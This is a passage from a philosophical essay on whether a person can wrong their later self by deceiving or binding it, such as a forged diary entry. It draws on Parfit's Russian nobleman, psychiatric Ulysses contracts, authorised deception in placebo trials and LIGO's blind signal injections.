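In *Wronging Oneself*, Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt defend the view that people have the same basic rights against themselves as against anyone else. This view makes room for duties to oneself, but it may not help the later self. The paper opens with a narrator who takes a neighbour's bike without asking, pinches the neighbour's arm and reads the neighbour's private emails, then reveals that he is the neighbour. He has wronged nobody, because people normally consent to what they do to themselves. The same reasoning implies that the diary keeper consented to the forgery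 by writing it.

The diary keeper also can't defend herself by saying that nobody can lie to themselves, and so nobody can wrong themselves by lying. *Towards a Holistic View of Self-Deception* quotes Kant's remark that a lie "requires a second person whom one intends to deceive", but she gets round this difficulty by forgetting.

### A later self that did not agree

The diary keeper consented to the false entry when she forged it, but her later self has to live with it on Tuesday. The philosopher Paul Schofield argues that a person sees an act from different perspectives at different times, and that a demand from a later perspective can create a duty now. Baehni (2023), in *Review of Schofield (2021)*, illustrates this with a smoker called Alan. Alan enjoys smoking and has no symptoms, but in 20 years he could legitimately demand that he had stopped. He can't waive that demand today, because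 he doesn't yet have the perspective of the person who will be ill. Schofield thinks that the young and the old Alan are one person, so his argument doesn't need Hedden's comparison of a later self to someone else.

Parfit reaches a similar conclusion by comparing future selves to future generations. We can make things worse for them, but they "have no vote" and can't defend themselves because they don't exist yet. He concludes that it is wrong to treat a future self in any way that it would be wrong to treat another person. If he is right, misleading one's later self by forging a diary is as hard to justify as misleading a friend that way.

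The view that people can't consent on behalf of their later selves seems too strict. Muñoz gives the example of having his wisdom teeth out under sedation. He will be groggy and uncomfortable for a while, but the operation will spare him worse pain later. On that view, he wrongs his later self by agreeing to the operation, and the dentist wrongs it too. Schofield replies that his theory doesn't settle how much harm people may do to their later selves. Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, answers that Schofield then has to explain why duties to a later self are so much weaker than duties to other people.

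Muñoz's *Review of Duty to Self, by Paul Schofield* considers a more modest position, on which a later refusal overrides earlier consent. For example, a patient who agrees to surgery in the morning may change their mind in the afternoon. Muñoz points out that this isn't enough for Schofield, who needs the earlier consent to be invalid from the start. But it still counts against the diary keeper's forgery, because it lets her decide things for her later self only if that self can still refuse, and the forgery works by preventing refusal. A sedated patient can't refuse either, but he was willing until he lost consciousness, whereas the diary keeper forged the entry because she expected her later self to be unwilling.

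Consent also has to be informed, and the philosopher Yuliya Kanygina holds that the same is true of releasing oneself from a duty. In her example, as Schaab describes it, a medical student injects himself with an experimental drug in a fit of bravado, while a leading scientist injects herself after carefully weighing the risk. Only the scientist releases herself from the duty not to harm herself. The diary keeper doesn't release anyone from a duty when she stays at home on Tuesday, because she doesn't know there is anything to object to.

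Predicting that the diary keeper's later self would have agreed to the trick does little to justify it. As Schofield says, knowing that someone would let me into their house if I asked doesn't entitle me to walk in. Schaab adds that consent given afterwards comes too late to change whether the act was wrong. The diary keeper may be glad on Thursday that she missed the meeting, and may forgive the trick, but she didn't agree to it.

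Another objection to Schofield is that an act can create the perspective from which a person later objects to it. Schaab imagines playing video games now and regretting it in two months, when he has missed the deadline for a paper. If he had worked on the paper, he might have grown tired of it and stopped caring about the deadline. In that case, his later interest in the deadline exists only because he played, so it is hard to say that playing set that interest back. The same could be said in defence of Nick, the creationist who arranged to become an evolutionist, since his later values exist only because of his plan. This defence doesn't excuse the diary keeper, because she expected to feel obliged to attend no matter what she wrote, and the forgery changes only her belief about the date.

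In *Lecture 6*, Pettigrew (2025) accepts that morality limits how people may treat themselves, but thinks these limits are weaker than the limits on how they may treat others. He tries to explain this by imagining an unconscious flautist who is attached to your bloodstream until you die. The flautist will then wake up and live a life whose quality depends on how you lived yours. You may have no duty to live for the flautist's sake, but it would be callous to ignore their interests completely. Pettigrew also suggests that each present self has something like a property right in the body it shares with its other selves. This right is limited because what one self does with the body affects the others.

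Both ideas give people considerable freedom to live as they like now and let their later selves deal with the results. The forgery is harder to defend in this way, because its purpose is to control what the later self does with its own time. How much this matters depends on what is at stake. A woman who sets her clock fast so that she gets to work on time takes only a few minutes from her later self, which is a very minor wrong if it is wrong at all.

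### The Russian nobleman

An earlier self may claim authority over a later one because it expects to lose values that it regards as essential. In Parfit's example, a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise to refuse, even if he begs. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking for her consent is "only his corrupted later self".

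In middle age he does ask her. Parfit thinks that a person of sound mind can normally release others from commitments they made to him, whatever those commitments say. If a general orders an attack at dawn, tells his troops to ignore any later order to the contrary, and then orders a retreat, they should retreat. So the wife can think her promise still holds only if she thinks she made it, in some sense, to someone else. Parfit finds it natural for her to feel this way. She loves the young man she married, and he is no longer there to release her, much as the dead can't release us from promises we made to them.

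This explains the wife's loyalty better than it explains the young man's authority. If he and the middle-aged landowner are the same person, the landowner can cancel the arrangement. If they are different people, the young man has given away an inheritance that will belong to somebody else. He might avoid this difficulty by saying that the peasants have a just claim to the land, but then his case depends on what the landowner owes them, not on his authority over his later self.

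Philosophers disagree about what the example shows. According to the Encyclopedia, Schofield treats the young man as wronging his later self by limiting its choices. Pettigrew warns that intuitions about the case are fragile and may depend on the reader's politics. Someone who sides with the wife might feel differently if a young conservative had tied up his fortune for fear of becoming a socialist.

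Whatever its faults, the young man's arrangement is not hidden from his later self. The landowner knows about the document and can tell his wife why he has changed his mind, and she might decide that he is right. Suppose the young man had instead forged the family papers, so that his later self believed he had inherited only a small house. The peasants would still get the land, but the landowner would never have the chance to argue that he had learned something.

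### Losing one's judgement or learning something

Parfit treats the nobleman differently from someone who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes and later begs for one. The friend may refuse without thinking that the smoker has become another person, because addiction clouds judgement. Extreme pain or stress can also cloud judgement, and so could the Sirens' song. Parfit assumes that nothing has clouded the nobleman's judgement.

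In that case, the change may be an improvement. Bagchi (2025), in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, argues that being ready to revise one's values is morally valuable, although it conflicts with other things that matter. Long-term commitments serve a person's older values at the expense of their updated ones. Someone who treats every later disagreement with their present values as corruption assumes that they have nothing left to learn.

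It helps to ask what caused the change. In an example from Schaab, reported in the Encyclopedia, someone promises himself to save money for a laptop and then hears that his salary will rise. He can reasonably drop the promise because he has learned something relevant to it. A smoker who wants a cigarette has usually learned nothing new about smoking. It also helps to ask whether the change lasts. If a person repeatedly gives in to the same impulse and disowns it the next day, the impulse is unlikely to be wise. A view that someone has held for ten years and can explain deserves more respect.

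None of this is conclusive. The landowner can give reasons for keeping his land, but he also profits from believing them. The young man isn't a neutral judge either, since he has never had to run an estate.

The earlier self can't know which kind of change to expect, so it has a reason to prefer arrangements that can tell them apart. Suppose the young Russian expects to change his mind and puts the chance that he will have learned something at 30 percent. Forged papers would then override his better judgement 30 percent of the time. His wife might recognise real learning in two cases out of three, and give in to mere cynicism in one case out of ten. She would wrongly refuse him 10 percent of the time and wrongly give in 7 percent of the time, so she would be wrong 17 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for the forged papers.

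### Ulysses contracts in psychiatry

People with bipolar disorder often have severe episodes in which they refuse treatment, but recover their judgement between episodes. With a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, a person who is well can consent to compulsory admission and treatment in a future crisis. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that the person draws up the directive with the treatment team, and that a member of the team also signs it. The person can't revoke it in the circumstances it covers, unlike an ordinary advance directive.

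The Netherlands has had legal provisions for self-binding directives since 2008 and updated them in 2020, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023). German law makes advance directives binding in mental healthcare but has no explicit provisions for self-binding ones. Some other jurisdictions in Europe, North America and Australasia have begun to provide for self-binding directives.

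The largest survey of patients' views is British. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analyses the answers that 932 people with a diagnosis of bipolar disorder gave in late 2017. Of these, 719 (77 percent) thought a self-binding statement was a good idea, 120 (13 percent) were undecided and 90 (10 percent) were against it. The paper also examines the reasons that 565 of the respondents gave.

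| What people mentioned in their reasons | In favour (463 people) | Undecided (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their thinking is distorted when they are unwell | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| Their thinking is valid when they are unwell | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Practical problems with writing or using a directive | 14% | 97% | 51% |

Most supporters therefore saw their refusals during an episode as a loss of judgement, while many opponents did not. Support also came from people who had experienced compulsion. Among those who gave reasons, 36 percent of supporters had been in compulsory detention, compared with 25 percent of opponents.

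The 77 percent figure probably overstates support among patients in general. The charity Bipolar UK invited 20,134 people, and only 5.6 percent, some of them carers, completed the survey. Respondents first read that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea. They were then asked whether doctors should respect a care plan that the person no longer agrees with. The wording didn't mention treatment by force.

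More recently, van Melle and colleagues interviewed patients and professionals in the Netherlands with experience of legally enforceable directives. Interviews can reveal problems that a questionnaire misses, but neither method can establish whether people with a directive do better than they would have without one.

The hardest problem is deciding when to use a directive. It does the most good early in an episode, when the person may still be able to make a sound decision. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that the person resisting treatment will most likely be legally competent at that time. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities goes further, calling for an end to all involuntary treatment. Gergel and colleagues think the survey counts against this position, because many patients want the option of compulsory treatment.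 But the survey can't show that a particular refusal is a symptom of the illness.

A patient who goes to hospital under a directive at least knows what is happening. They can protest, and what they say may show the staff that their judgement is sound. Once they have recovered, they can rewrite the directive. If a doctor instead got them to hospital by pretending they had a routine appointment, they would lose the chance to object, so the staff would not hear their objection even if it was a good one.

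### Agreeing beforehand to be deceived

People sometimes consent to being deceived. Researchers who study placebos may need to mislead participants, because what someone believes about a pill can change its effect. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* recommends what it calls authorised deception, in which researchers tell people before they volunteer that some descriptions of the study may be misleading, without saying which ones. In a study of the stimulant dexamfetamine, the consent form stated that some information or instructions "may be inaccurate". According to the article, this was a step in the right direction but too vague.

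*Honesty in Human Subject Research* suggests that researchers should name the area in which they may deceive participants and rule out deception everywhere else. For example, they could say that they may mislead participants about a pill's effectiveness but nothing else. The statement has to be specific enough for valid consent but vague enough not to spoil the experiment.

Not everyone finds this acceptable. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* reports discussions of several designs with potential participants, including doctors. The group didn't agree that any of the designs was acceptable, although only one person, a psychiatrist, thought deception was wrong in all research.

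Physicists have arranged for colleagues to deceive them on a larger scale. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-wave Observatory (LIGO) detects gravitational waves by measuring tiny movements of suspended mirrors. Its staff can push these mirrors to imitate a passing wave, as Biwer, Barker and colleagues describe in *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (2016). They usually mark these test signals in the data. For some periods, however, LIGO and its partner Virgo agreed that a small team could insert signals without telling the people who analysed the data. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010) explains that even the number of these signals was secret and could be zero. The collaborations wanted to test how well their scientists would judge a possible discovery.

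*Gravitational Waves* (2012) describes the most elaborate of these tests. The scientists found a strong signal that seemed to come from the direction of the constellation Canis Major, and they nicknamed it the Big Dog. Nearly everyone soon agreed that it was either a real event or a secret test. They analysed it in full, wrote a polished article and voted to submit it for publication if the envelope that would reveal a test was empty. When they opened the envelope, they learned that the signal was a test.

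The collaborations took care that these signals didn't mislead anyone else. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) reports that the scientists removed the secret signals from their published results. *The LIGO Open Science Center* (2014) describes how they also published the times and details of the test signals from that period so that outside data users could exclude them. In one case, the scientists learned a signal's details before they had finished checking data from a period of seismic noise, so they couldn't complete that part of the test without knowing the answer.

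These deceptions were acceptable because the people who might be deceived had agreed to the practice and remembered agreeing. Each deception was limited in subject and time, someone always knew the truth, and everyone affected learned it afterwards. Some ways of misleading a later self meet these conditions better than others.

| Arrangement | Does the person know they may be misled? | Who knows the truth in the meantime? | When do they find out? |
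|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo study with authorised deception | Yes | The researchers | Normally after the study |
| LIGO's secret signals | Yes | A small team | When they open the envelope |
| Clock that a friend has set fast by an unknown amount | Yes | The friend | Whenever the friend tells them |
| The diary keeper's forged entry | No, they have forgotten | Nobody who was involved | Only by accident |
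| Sammy's invented past | No, they have forgotten | Perhaps the trustee | Never, if the plan works |

The diary keeper could improve her arrangement by allowing a friend to enter a wrong date for at most two unimportant meetings a year, on condition that the friend tells her afterwards. She would remember this agreement and could end it at any time. But her plan depends on her not checking the dates, and she might then ring the organiser whenever she wanted to avoid a meeting. LIGO's scientists also knew that a signal might be false, but this didn't spoil the test, because the team wanted them to check it as carefully as possible.

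If she has an arrangement with a friend, she may ask the friend for the truth early. Parfit's example of the general suggests that a person of sound mind can cancel her earlier instructions, so the friend should tell her. If her judgement seems clouded to the friend, the friend might decline to answer. She would then at least know that the friend was keeping something from her, which a new lie would hide.

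### What the earlier self owes to other people

The diary keeper can't release herself from what she owes others, even if she can release herself from what she owes herself. Suppose she had promised to bring the only key to the meeting room. On Tuesday, her colleagues wait in the corridor while she sits at home. It would be unfair to blame her for staying home, since she has no reason to think she is breaking a promise. But her colleagues can blame her for forging the entry, because she knew then what it would lead to. Philosophers call this way of assigning blame tracing. The usual example is a drunk driver who can no longer react in time but is at fault for getting drunk when he knew he would be driving.

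People can also have a duty to others to keep their own beliefs accurate. Schaab mentions a health professional who owes it to her patients to get enough rest, even though the duty concerns how she treats herself. She presumably owes them accurate notes for the same reason. If she altered a record to stop worrying about a mistake, she might later rely on it in good faith and prescribe the wrong drug.

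Declining information can harm others too. Suppose a man turns down a free inspection of his van because he would have to cancel a trip if it found a fault. One van in 20 has faulty brakes, and faulty brakes cause an accident on one such trip in 10. He is taking a 1 in 200 risk that the inspection could have removed. If he has an accident, not knowing about the brakes doesn't excuse him, because he chose not to find out. He is still less reckless than someone who drives knowing the brakes are faulty, because that person is taking a 1 in 10 risk.

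An examiner who covers the names on exam scripts also arranges not to know something, but does so to treat the candidates fairly. It matters what the information would have led the person to do, and who bears the risk of their not having it.

The time between the arrangement and the harm makes little difference. Parfit imagines leaving broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. The delay doesn't excuse whoever left it there. He also thinks that others could plausibly reply "It was you" to a bank robber who says that only his past self committed the robbery.

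Parfit allows that people may deserve less punishment when they have changed a great deal. A man of ninety who has won the Nobel Peace Prize may not deserve punishment for injuring a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty. John Locke thought that people who have forgotten their crimes deserve no punishment, but Parfit thinks that forgetting alone is not enough. This seems right, especially when the person arranged to forget. Otherwise the official who forges her files could escape blame by making sure that she believed them.

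The diary keeper has forgotten making the false entry but has otherwise hardly changed. When her colleagues ask why she didn't bring the key, she may sincerely blame a mistake in her diary. If she later finds out that she made the entry on purpose, she owes them an apology for falsifying the diary as well as for wasting their morning.
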